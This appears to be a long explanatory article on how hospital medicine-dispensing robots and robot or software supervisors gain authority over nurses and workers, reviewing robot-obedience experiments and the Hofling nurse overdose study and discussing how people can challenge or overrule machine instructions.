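# Robot authority over hospital medicines and over workers: failures to challenge the machine, and ways to keep humans able to overrule it

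## Dispensing robots, machine supervisors and what gives them authority

Hospitals use robots to pick, pack and carry medicines. Employers use software, and very occasionally a physical robot, to assign work and monitor workers. In both settings, people may follow a machine's instruction even when they doubt it.

A robot might bring a hospital patient two evening tablets when there was only one the day before. The doctor may have raised the dose or someone may have made a mistake, and the patient can swallow the tablets or ask. In a workplace, an employee might slow down on a dull computer task and want to stop, and a machine might tell them to keep working. Researchers have staged the workplace case in the laboratory, and *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* reports that a robot posing as an authority figure could pressure people into continuing a highly tedious task. The patient, unlike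 the employee, can end up taking the dose without anyone ordering it, and following one prescription from the doctor's screen to the bed helps explain why.

### The path of a medicine order

In US hospitals, a physician usually prescribes a medicine, a pharmacist prepares and dispenses it, and a nurse gives it to the patient (Schneider, 2018, *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*). Machines are now involved in each handoff between them.

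The prescriber types the order into a computer. In nearly all US hospitals the program also warns of allergies, interactions and doubtful doses, though Schneider adds that many of these warnings are false alarms and that staff tire of them. A pharmacist then reviews the order. In one count that Schneider cites, this review caught three errors per 1,000 prescriptions. In 2005, 60% of US hospitals let nurses have a medicine before a pharmacist had reviewed the order; by 2017, 11% did.

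From there the order can go to a dispensing robot, a pharmacy machine that picks and packs doses from electronic orders. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, studied one at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam. The robot puts each dose in a small barcoded plastic bag and hangs the bags a patient needs for the next 12 to 24 hours on a ring, with a label giving the patient, the drugs and the times. Many hospitals rely instead on a dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled drug store on the ward from which nurses take doses themselves. Cabinets often stay shut until a pharmacist has approved the order, and some then open only the pocket that holds the ordered drug. Cabinets are far more common in the United States, where Schneider reports that 70% of hospitals used them to dispense on the wards in 2017 and 8% had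 a central packing robot. Drug Store News, reporting on a 2023 survey, described hospitals as still moving automated dispensing out of the central pharmacy.

In some hospitals, a delivery robot takes the packed doses to the ward. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a review, describes the use of one model, called TUG. Pharmacy staff called the robot, keyed in its stops and loaded it, and nurses unloaded it when it arrived. It did not carry urgent doses or controlled drugs. Nurses found it reliable but disliked having to do the sorting and storing that pharmacy technicians had previously done for them.

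Before the patient takes a tablet, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug packet at the bedside. The computer compares both with the electronic order. If the drug does not match the order, the scanner gives a warning sound or light, according to *Conceptual Framework of the Impact of Health Technology on Healthcare System*.

The prescriber, the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient could each object, but they have very different information. The prescriber knows the reason for the dose, the pharmacist has the order and the record, the nurse has the order and can see the patient, and the patient has only the tablet in its bag.

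### A dose halved at 11:00

When a patient's orders change during the day, medicines packed in advance no longer match them. Schneider mentions this weakness and says that robots made the packing more accurate without solving the problem.

Suppose a patient takes one 10 mg tablet at 12:00, 18:00 and 06:00. The robot packs at 08:00 for the next 24 hours. At 11:00 the doctor halves the dose.

| Time | What happens | Dose in the order | Dose in the bag |
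|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The robot packs three bags | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| 11:00 | The doctor halves the dose | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| 12:00 | The nurse picks up the first bag | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| 08:00 next day | The robot packs again | 5 mg | 5 mg |

The bags on the ward are out of date for 21 hours. Unless someone removes them or splits the tablets, the patient gets 30 mg in that time instead of the 15 mg the doctor wanted. The gap could be longer on three of the Rotterdam wards, where pharmacy staff filled the medicine carts on Fridays with enough for 72 hours. A change late on a Friday morning could leave old doses in the cart until Monday.

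Some evidence from outside hospitals suggests that changes do get lost like this. *Impact of electronic prescribing on medication changes* (2025) looked at machine-packed medicines for people in home care, before and after their doctors moved from paper to electronic prescribing. Recorded treatment changes rose by 60%. One likely reason is that with paper prescribing, some changes never left the doctor's office, or the pharmacy registered them wrongly. Doctors may also have made more changes because the new system made it easier, so the 60% rise doesn't measure how many changes were lost before.

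Whether the noon scan would catch the old dose depends on how the doctor wrote the new order. If it names a 5 mg tablet, a system like Rotterdam's shows an alert, because the strength on the bag is wrong. If it names half of a 10 mg tablet, the drug, strength and form all match, and the Rotterdam system did not check the number of tablets. Nurses there complained about this. Other systems do react to half tablets, but they can then show warnings when the nurse has made no mistake. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* reports that nurses on a British ward scanned 243 doses and got 14 warnings. One of the 14 pointed to a real mistake, a nurse's choice of tablets when the order was for an injection. Two came up because the patient needed half a tablet. The numbers are small, but a nurse who mostly sees warnings when nothing is wrong has some reason to click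 past the next one.

Suppose the change reaches the pharmacy but is itself wrong, because the doctor meant to pick 5 mg from the menu and picked 20 mg. If 20 mg is an ordinary dose of this drug for other patients, the pharmacist may well approve it. The next morning the robot packs 20 mg and prints 20 mg on the label, and at noon the scan shows a match. *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, a case study of a hospital that linked the two systems, explains that a doctor who prescribes on the computer is in effect also writing the label. This prevents copying errors between the order and the packet, but because nobody retypes the order, a slip at the keyboard goes straight to the packet. A 2013 overdose at a San Francisco hospital followed this pattern.

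In the remaining case, everything works. The doctor halves the dose, the pharmacist approves the change, and the robot packs the medicine correctly. The patient finds half a tablet, or a smaller one in another colour, and cannot tell that this is right. German hospitals print a lot of information on the bags. For patients in Bochum, the hospital group Knappschaft Kliniken lists the name, the time, the drug, the number and appearance of the tablets, and a code to scan for the package leaflet, so that patients can compare the contents with what they take at home. This helps patients check whether the tablet matches the label, but it does not tell them that a doctor changed the dose at 11:00, or why.

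This suspicion is reasonable. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* (2026) found at least one unintended discrepancy in the dispensing of oral medicines for 51 of 215 patients. Of the 90 discrepancies, 24 were wrong single doses and 17 were wrongly split tablets. Patients who refuse every changed dose will miss correct ones, but accepting every change without question will eventually lead to taking a wrong one. They can avoid both problems by asking someone who can see the order and the reason for it.

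### What the barcode check can and cannot catch

A barcode scan checks whether the drug the nurse is holding matches the order. It can confirm that the drug is what the patient needs only if the order is correct. Accounts of the technology often say that it ensures the right patient, drug, dose, route and time, but "right" here means "as ordered". The staff who run these systems know this. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* (2022), from Helsinki, states that the barcode process relies on correct orders.

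The check is worth having within that limit. Jessurun and colleagues sent observers to six wards in a Rotterdam hospital before and after it introduced the packing robot and the scanners together. The share of doses given with at least one error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and the share with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. All five potentially harmful errors that remained involved drugs the nurses had not scanned. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so other changes over those two years may have contributed. The researchers defined an error as a departure from the order or from the hospital's protocols for giving medicines, so a nurse who correctly followed an order for the wrong dose would usually not have been counted as making an error.

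Nurses in Rotterdam also scanned much less than the hospital intended. They scanned the drug in 55.9% of administrations and the patient in 13.6%. Some stuck patients' barcodes to the beds, or carried several patients' already scanned medicines on one cart. The observers noted that there were too few scanners, that scanners were slow, and that some medicines had no barcodes. A hospital that relies on the scan as its last defence may find that nurses skip it when they are busy.

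### What was in use in 2026

Croatia is equipping 40 hospitals with packing systems of this kind, at a cost of 23 million euros. The news site tportal reported in July 2026 that the doctor prescribes electronically, a robot in the hospital pharmacy prepares each patient's medicines for the next 24 hours, and a nurse makes the final check before giving them. The head of the pharmacy in Pula said that the robot had made things easier for the nurses but increased the work in her own department, because it needs so much preparation. The head of pharmacy at the Dubrava hospital in Zagreb described a larger role for pharmacists in supervising prescriptions. If this holds up in practice, it matters more than the packing, because someone with time to think would be checking prescriptions while a wrong order can still be stopped.

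In the United States, the visible machines are delivery robots. When Serve Robotics (2026) announced that it was buying the maker of one model, Moxi, it reported nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospital facilities and over 1.25 million completed deliveries. These are company figures, and they do not separate medicines from other loads. The maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version in August. PYMNTS reports that robots from another firm, Relay, carry medicines, specimens and equipment at HCA Florida JFK Hospital. FOX 13 News' *Meet Turbo Teddy* describes a robot at a children's hospital in Tampa that makes 10 to 20 runs a day with medicines too delicate for the hospital's tube system, including chemotherapy. It opens secure doors with its own staff badge.

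Robots also mix infusions in Beijing hospitals. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden*, describe a machine with three arms, one each for the infusion bag, the vial and the syringe. A pharmacist loads the drawers, logs the name and quantity of each item, and taps the screen to start when a prescription arrives. The pharmacist still handles unusual doses and questions about whether two drugs are compatible. Commercial trials of this machine began only in 2025, and the claim that it cuts staffing by over 80% appears to come from the manufacturer. A three-armed mixing robot at Beijing Anzhen Hospital's Tongzhou branch makes up to 180 doses an hour, according to the pharmacy director in People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation*.

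In most of these hospitals, a member of staff still gives the patient the medicines that the robot has handled. The robot in the opening example brings tablets directly to the patient, which is not yet ordinary practice. BD, which makes dispensing cabinets, plans to show pharmacists a concept in December 2026 in which Moxi would bring a patient's medicines to a clinician or to just outside the room. BD calls the demonstration exploratory.

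### How a machine that gives no orders comes to have authority

These machines get their authority mainly from their place in the workflow. Hardly any of them give instructions. The packing robot has no voice, and the delivery robot just opens a drawer. But by the time a bag reaches the nurse, a doctor has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has usually approved it, so a nurse who questions the bag is also questioning them. The nurse can give the dose in a minute, but querying it means making a telephone call while other patients wait.

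Software can tighten this further. Before the Helsinki hospital brought in its new records system, nurses could give a medicine regardless of the original order, but afterwards the process depended on the order. Deference on the ward is much older than the machines. Schneider writes that when nurses still made up doses from bulk stock, hospitals expected them to give what the physician had ordered without question. Moving the packing to the pharmacy added a second check and cut errors by as much as half.

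Hospitals also vouch for the machines. ALB FILS KLINIKUM (2026), a German hospital, tells patients in a leaflet that its packing system guarantees maximum safety in their drug treatment. Kliniken Köln promises tablets that arrive at the bed packed, checked and tailored to the patient. A patient who has read such claims has a reason not to speak up about an unfamiliar tablet.

Machine supervisors get their authority more directly. Most are software. Their work is usually called automated management, in which a program assigns and measures work and warns or dismisses workers, with or without a robot body. Supervisors with bodies are largely experimental. In one experiment at SWPS University in Poland, 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. Researchers often use the Wizard-of-Oz method for such studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants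 believe is autonomous.

Shane Saunderson, who studies persuasive robots, distinguishes between formal and real authority, according to University of Toronto Engineering. Formal authority comes from a role, such as boss, teacher or parent. Real authority comes from control over rewards, penalties or decisions. A program that can dismiss a worker has much real authority, whatever its title. A cabinet that will not open has some real authority over one drug. A delivery robot has almost no authority of either kind.

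Yet people may still defer to the delivery robot because of its perceived authority, the standing they grant a machine to tell them what to do, whether or not anyone has given it that right. A robot's manner can affect this perception. *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* is a field study of which robot movements convey a sense of authority to the people nearby. Sources disagree about how much authority a care robot should have. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) cites one study in which people felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients, and another source that favoured a robot acting as a neutral third party and getting patients to do what is good for them, such as taking their medication.

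Obedience means doing what an authority orders although one would rather not. JoVE's *Obedience* defines it more loosely, as submission with little protest. The stricter definition is more useful here because reluctance separates obedience from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so missing its errors. In the earlier example of the wrongly entered 20 mg, a nurse who thinks the dose is too high but follows the system's instruction to give it is obeying. A nurse who sees the scanner report a match and never considers the dose shows automation bias. The two nurses need different help. The first needs someone who will answer the telephone and take the doubt seriously, and the second needs a reason to look at the dose.

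To challenge an instruction is to question it aloud or in the record before acting on it. The nurse who rings the pharmacy about the 20 mg has challenged it, even if the pharmacist says it is fine and she then gives it. An override is a human decision that takes effect instead of the machine's, and it can be a refusal or a bypass. A refusal is declining to do what the machine instructs, as when the nurse leaves the 20 mg in the bag. A bypass is making the machine release or permit what it withholds, as when she gets a cabinet to release a drug that no pharmacist has yet approved. A mistaken refusal means the patient misses a dose he needed, while a mistaken bypass means he gets a drug that nobody else has checked.

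An employee who stops working despite the program's instruction to continue has refused it. A manager who makes the program restore shifts it withheld from that employee has bypassed it. Refusing often puts the employee's job at risk, but a manager can usually bypass the program without that risk.

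## Experiments with a robot as the boss

Unlike employees, people in a laboratory experiment lose nothing by refusing orders, so researchers can see how far people obey a robot when they are free not to. Participants usually obey it to some extent, but less than they obey a person in the same role. It is harder to tell whether they are obeying the robot or the researchers who put it in charge, which matters for any employer who gives a robot authority over workers.

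### Eighty minutes of renaming files

Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada ran the experiment behind *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* They told participants that they were collecting examples for machine-learning systems and wanted as much data as each person would give. The task was to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there would be. *Aye, robot* (2014), from the university's news service, UM Today, mentions other dull tasks, such as singing at different pitches and clicking on an icon repeatedly.

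Participants could leave at any time. James Young and Derek Cormier, two of the researchers, write in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that participants heard this twice and read it once. The script told them "you are in control", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The data collection was a pretext for seeing what happened when a bored person tried to stop and the experimenter pressed them to go on.

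When participants tried to stop, the experimenter said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the experimenter said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. Participants who still insisted after that could leave. If they gave in and went back to work, the prompts started over the next time they tried to stop. The researchers counted participants as obedient if they were still working after 80 minutes. The method came from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who in the 1960s had an experimenter press people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

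The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice, for the other half. Nao sat on a desk, looked around the room and gestured as it spoke. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot, using some prepared lines and improvising others. To give the operator time to react, the researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time". They also said they were helping the engineering department test the robot's artificial intelligence.

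When the actor was in charge, 86% of participants worked to the end, compared with 46% when the robot was. People argued with the robot, proposed compromises and tried to reason with it, although Young and Cormier had expected them to more or less ignore it. Many pointed out that they were free to leave and then carried on, as did some who said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

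These participants challenged the instruction without refusing it. The ones who suspected a fault are the most relevant to a hospital or a warehouse, because someone who thinks a machine is faulty has a good reason to stop and fetch a person. But they would normally have asked the experimenter, and here the experimenter was the robot. Several of them would probably have left if there had been a telephone on the desk and someone at the other end who could confirm that they were free to go.

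### How thin the evidence is

The researchers' public accounts give percentages but no head counts. The smallest groups of nearly equal size that fit both percentages are 13 and 14 people, with 6 of 13 finishing for the robot and 12 of 14 for the actor. Larger groups could also fit and would make the evidence stronger, but small ones seem more likely because *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) calls the work an initial investigation.

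An exact test on those counts starts from the assumption that it made no difference who gave the orders. The same 18 of the 27 people would then have finished anyway, and only chance would have decided how many of them were in the robot's group. There are 20,058,300 ways to choose the 13 people who get the robot, and 748,476 of them (3.7%) put six or fewer finishers in that group. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction, with 12 or 13 finishers in the robot's group, add another 0.9%. Chance would therefore produce a result this extreme about 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

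The figure would be 10% if a seventh participant had stayed to the end with the robot, or 12% if one of the twelve had quit early with the actor. The robot's rate is also very uncertain, because 6 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 75%.

The experiment shows that a small robot can keep some people at a dull task they want to stop, but it can't support a figure as exact as "nearly half". UM Today suggested that people will obey robots as predictably as they obey humans, which is hard to reconcile with obedience rates of 46% for the robot and 86% for the human. The researchers were more careful, and wrote that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human.

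### Other robots, and a replication in Poland

The Manitoba group later tested machines that looked less like a person. With a disc-shaped, Roomba-type robot, 38% of participants worked to the end, and with a robot resembling a computer server with lights and sounds, 50% did. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

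The rates reported alongside these for Nao and for a human are again 46% and 86%. Cormier and Young co-wrote both papers, so these rates probably come from the same participants as in 2013 and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The new groups also look small. If 16 people worked under each new machine, the difference between 38% and 50% was two people. That group size would be consistent with the 32 participants in a 2015 report from the same research group. Groups this small could easily miss a real effect of the robot's body.

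The SWPS University experiment in Poland was a separate replication that used a humanoid robot called Pepper. The obedience rates were 63% for the robot and 75% for a human. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) describe the robot's rate as "notably lower" in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, but Maj calls it slightly lower in the university's account.

It is unclear from either description whether the difference is statistically significant, which depends on the size of the groups. A gap between 63% and 75% would be significant by the usual test only with at least roughly 115 people in each group. Psychologists at the same university have used groups of 20 and 40 in other obedience experiments. With 40 in each group, the percentages would correspond to 25 and 30 people, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Unless the groups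 were unusually big, the experiment does not establish that people obeyed the robot less, although the difference is in the same direction as the Manitoba result.

Participants in the Polish experiment got verbal encouragement whenever they seemed reluctant, for example when they paused for more than ten seconds, while those in Manitoba got it only after they tried to quit. The two experiments therefore measured slightly different things. Some of the Polish participants who finished may never have wanted to stop, so they would not have been obeying in the strict sense.

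People worked more slowly for the robot. The university reports averages of 82 seconds a file and 224 files under the robot, compared with 23 seconds a file and 355 files under the human. It does not explain how it calculated these averages, and they can't simply be multiplied to get total working times. 224 files at 82 seconds each would take just over five hours, while 355 files at 23 seconds each would take about two and a quarter hours.

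The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated each person's time per file and then averaged those times, which gives a lot of weight to very slow people. Suppose two people each work for 80 minutes. One renames 400 files, at 12 seconds each, and the other renames 32, at 150 seconds each. Their averages are 81 seconds per file and 216 files, close to the figures for the robot, although together they spent only 22 seconds per file. If the Polish averages were calculated this way, a few people who had nearly stopped working could account for most of the 82 seconds.

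The number of files is the safer comparison, and it was 37% lower under the robot. People who gave up early may account for some of that drop. But even if they had all renamed nothing, the difference between 63% and 75% would reduce the total by only 16%, so slower work probably explains much of the rest. People who don't want to argue with a robot can also slow down, which an employer would miss by counting only how many stayed at their desks.

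### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested whether people would obey a robot that told them to hurt someone, rather than to do a harmless task like renaming files. They used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, in which the participant presses a button for a stronger electric shock each time a "student" in the next room makes a mistake. The student is an actor and gets no shocks. Milgram's buttons went up to 450 volts, but researchers now stop at the tenth, marked 150 volts, to limit the stress on participants.

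A professor instructed 20 people and a robot instructed another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

Groups of 20 are too small to show that it made no difference who was in charge, even though the results were identical. The difference from the professor's 18 would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer people had obeyed the robot. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 21 percentage points in either direction. A gap as large as Manitoba's 40 points is therefore unlikely here, but the 12-point gap in the Polish file experiment is well within that range.

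The procedure may also be too easy to complete. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), another SWPS University experiment, 36 of 40 people in the standard version, again 90%, went to the tenth button for a human experimenter. When nearly everyone goes to the end, there is little room to show that one authority is weaker than another. Pressing ten buttons also takes much less time than 80 minutes of renaming files, and uneasy participants have fewer chances to change their minds.

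### Practising for a coach

Robots did much worse than people in two American studies, reported together in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021). Participants were supposed to practise finding hostile vehicles in blurred radar images until they felt ready for a test, while a coach told them how many they had found. There was no test, and the researchers made up the scores, which were always just above the pass mark. The first four times a participant pressed the button to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, more strongly each time. The fifth press ended the session.

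These robots followed a program, with no hidden operator, and did not respond to questions outside it. The human coach kept to the same script, which makes the comparison fairer than Manitoba's, where the actor's replies were more varied than the robot's. The researchers measured how long people kept practising between their first and fifth attempts to stop.

| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force cadets |
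|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, the small humanoid | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc on wheels | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | not used | 7.8 minutes |

Differences this large between the human and the robots would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Part of the cadet data had already appeared in a 2019 paper, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Baxter, the bigger robot, did no better than the small ones, although the researchers had thought its size might make it more imposing. Being in the same room as the coach rather than seeing it on live video had only a weak effect.

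Some of the human coaches' advantage probably came from their status, which the robots lacked. The civilians' coach was one of the researchers, and the cadets' coach was a fourth-year cadet at an academy with a strict chain of command, where most of the participants were in their first year. The cadets practised six minutes longer than the civilians for a human coach and about as long for the robots, as one would expect if they were responding to her rank. However, the two studies differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test this comparison. The other experiments have the same problem, because they compared robots with a man in a lab coat and a professor. None of these studies compared a robot with a person of no particular standing, such as a new temporary worker.

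Practising for ten more minutes is also not clear evidence of obedience. The task was hard, and participants who continued because the coach thought it wise may have been taking advice rather than following an order. Several participants later complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn, and the researchers suggest that this weakened the robots' authority more than the humans'.

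While they stayed, participants kept working properly for the robots, which seems to conflict with the slow work in Poland. In the civilian study, participants spent about the same time on each image and were similarly accurate whichever coach they had. The cadets spent longer on each image with Nao than with the human, 18.5 seconds against 14.1, and were no more accurate. The researchers interpreted the extra time as a sign of diligence, but it could equally be the slower pace that the Polish psychologists counted against their robot.

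### A robot that blocks the door, and one that punishes

In all these experiments, somebody had recruited the participants and introduced them to the robot, so people who appeared to obey the robot might have been obeying the researcher. To avoid this, researchers from the University of Technology Sydney put a robot in front of one exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. The robot told anyone who approached that the exit was closed. Another exit was 30 metres away, and people had enough room to walk around the robot.

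When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people used the other exit. When it no longer held the sign but raised itself up and spread its arms at anyone who kept coming, 29 of 48 people took the other exit. The threatening movements didn't appear to help, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so it is too early to say that they backfired.

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites this experiment as showing that people comply more with a robot guard that seems human-like. The evidence for that is very weak, because people who complied rated the robot 2.74 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.55 from those who didn't, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

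Most people followed a robot that no one had introduced, but the detour took half a minute, and many may have believed that the exit was closed. If so, they trusted what the robot told them and had little reason to resist. An 80-minute task that someone has already asked to leave is a much stronger test of obedience.

A boss can also impose penalties. The same 2025 paper cites work by Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish at all. In a Toronto experiment, a robot was also less persuasive when it had authority over people. But in another study, participants were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and when people in a different study worked with a human and a robot, whichever had authority influenced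 them more.

An employer's machine may not need this acceptance. If a program can dismiss people, an employee can lose their job even if they think the program has no right to dismiss them. The laboratory findings are more relevant to milder penalties that need the person's cooperation, such as repeating a task or reporting for retraining.

### Whose orders were people following?

The kind of robot made little difference overall. A machine like a computer server kept people obeying about as well as a humanoid did, and a six-foot robot did about as well as a disc on wheels. If the robots had authority of their own, one would expect the kind of robot to matter more.

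Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour. They asked 11 researchers how they stop participants from noticing that a hidden person controls a robot, and then had a robot do the opposite. It talked freely, answered after irregular delays, moved at uneven speeds and noticed what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment with 942 people, those who watched videos of this robot complied with more of its requests but rated its authority lower. People may therefore obey a machine without thinking it has any right to command them, perhaps because it seems clever or because they suspect someone is behind it. The participants were only responding to videos, so this is only weak evidence about how people would behave at work.

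An employer who thought the robot itself had authority would try to make it less commanding. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* proposes reminding people that a robot has no feelings to hurt. In Science in Poland, Maj suggests programming robots to warn people that robots can make mistakes. Both measures would be easy to try, but they would change little if people are deferring to someone other than the robot.

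There are good reasons to think that participants who obeyed the robot were obeying the people behind it. Chang and colleagues point out that in both the Manitoba and the coaching experiments, a human first had to present the robot as the experimenter or the coach. The Manitoba researchers also noted that participants might attribute the robot's authority to a person. Their participants believed that they were helping engineers test a robot, so walking out would have meant letting the engineers down.

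The researchers' authority can't be the full explanation. They backed the actor as much as the robot, so if only their authority had counted, people should have obeyed both equally. Some of that authority seems to be lost when a machine gives the orders. In Sydney, most people did as the robot asked with no researcher in sight, although they may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

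The most worrying explanation for employees is that participants were deferring to the people behind the robot. Employers control pay and can dismiss staff, which gives them authority that no researcher had over these participants. People who stayed for a robot when they were free to leave would presumably be even less likely to refuse one installed by their employer. The rates of 46% and 63% would then be too low for workplaces, and toning down the robot would matter less than what the employer tells staff about refusing it.

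Another view is that participants carry on because they believe in the research. The psychologists Haslam and Reicher argue that people in Milgram's experiments were willing followers who identified with science and its aims. The Manitoba prods appealed to that motive, since "we need more data" gives someone who wants to help science a reason to stay.

Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, tested this idea by presenting a shock experiment as either science or marketing research, inside or outside a university. Neither the stated purpose nor the location significantly affected obedience. This counts against the view that people obey out of loyalty to science, but perhaps not against a broader version, because people who agree to help with a marketing study may also want it to succeed. *Becoming a teacher* calls the evidence for Haslam and Reicher's theory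 very weak, but the paper comes from the same university as the marketing experiment, so this is the view of one side in the dispute.

If people kept working because they were committed to science, an employer using a robot boss can't rely on the same motive. Few people would rename files for 80 minutes out of loyalty to a warehouse's delivery targets. But nurses usually do share a purpose that a hospital machine's messages could appeal to, which is caring for patients. A nurse who doubts a dose might refuse a plain order to give it but comply with a message that the patient needs it now, so hospitals should be wary of such wording in any alert.

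People may also carry on because stopping means an unpleasant scene. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes Künstler's comparison of variants of Milgram's experiment. On average, 11% of people went to the end when they could stop without directly confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% when they had to confront him. The variants differed in other ways too, so confrontation may not explain the entire gap. This explanation fits the robot experiments fairly well, because most people would find it less awkward to defy a 58 cm robot than a man in a lab coat. It fits the coaching studies less well, because people only had to press a button to stop, and the human coach still kept them for more than twice as long.

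For an employer, this suggests giving staff a way to decline an instruction without arguing. A worker could press "no" on a screen and move on, and a supervisor could ask about it later.

Researchers also disagree about the wording of Milgram's prods. The first three were requests or suggestions and generally worked. The fourth told people that they had no choice, and it always led to refusal. Critics conclude that people were not following orders. *Becoming a teacher* replies that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth prod broke the experimenter's promise that people could withdraw at any time. On either reading, polite pressure worked better than a blunt order. The Manitoba robot never told anyone that they had no choice, so its 46% was also obtained with polite pressure. Workplace software that sends friendly reminders may be harder to refuse than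 software that threatens.

Milgram thought people obey because they enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. *Becoming a teacher* defends this explanation and tests one prediction from it, that participants who had first taught the student the material would feel more responsible for the student's mistakes and so obey less. Of the 40 who had taught, 31 went to the end, compared with 36 of the 40 who had only examined the student. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prod those who had taught significantly more often. If the idea is right, a nurse who has looked after a patient all week would be more likely to question a medicine bag from a robot than someone who only hands the bags out, and rotas that keep nurses with the same patients would be a modest safeguard.

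Deference to the people behind the robot seems to best explain why participants obeyed it. Reluctance to make a scene also seems to play some part, and the robot itself may have a little authority. A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. The researcher would introduce the robot, say that she does not mind whether participants obey it, and leave a telephone number for questions. The robot would have authority of its own if as many people stayed as before, but if nearly everyone left, participants had been deferring to the researcher.

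An employer could tell staff the same thing at any time. Telling them once, on their first day, would probably not be enough, because the Manitoba participants had heard or read three times that they could leave, and many quoted this to the robot and stayed anyway. Staff would need to be able to reach someone who can repeat it while the robot is still telling them to carry on.

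## Nurses and a doctor's telephoned overdose order, 1966 and 1977

In the robot experiments, people usually obeyed a human more than a machine. On a hospital ward the human giving the orders is a doctor, so judging whether nurses defer too much to machines first requires knowing how much they defer to doctors. Two field experiments, published in 1966 and 1977, tested whether nurses would follow a telephoned order to give an overdose. Almost every nurse in the first set out to do so because a stranger on the telephone said he was a doctor, while almost none did in the second.

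### Twenty milligrams of Astroten

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the first experiment in 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He was a stranger to all of them. He first had the nurse look in the ward's drug cupboard for Astroten, which according to its label should not exceed 10 mg a day. He then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

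The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. A hidden observer stopped the nurses before they could give Mr Jones anything, but 21 of the 22 had already fetched the drug and were on their way to him. They had four reasons to refuse:

- They did not know the caller and could not confirm that he was a doctor.
- Hospital rules did not allow them to give medicines on a telephoned instruction.
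- The drug was not on the ward's stock list.
- The dose was twice the maximum printed on the box.

US law also came to expect nurses to refuse such orders. According to LSU Law, a nurse has a duty to determine whether a doctor's drug order is reasonable and should not follow an order for an improper dose.

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. About half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but trusted the doctor's knowledge over the label and assumed the dose must be safe. If these answers are accurate, few of the nurses were reluctant, so most were not obeying in the strict sense. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. By contrast, nearly all of Milgram's participants protested in some way before carrying on, according to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*.

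The nurses' answers may not be fully accurate. Someone who has just been caught about to give an overdose has reason to make the decision sound sensible, and JoVE reports that the nurses felt embarrassed, mildly anxious and guilty. They also told the interviewers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused, so some may have complied mainly to avoid trouble.

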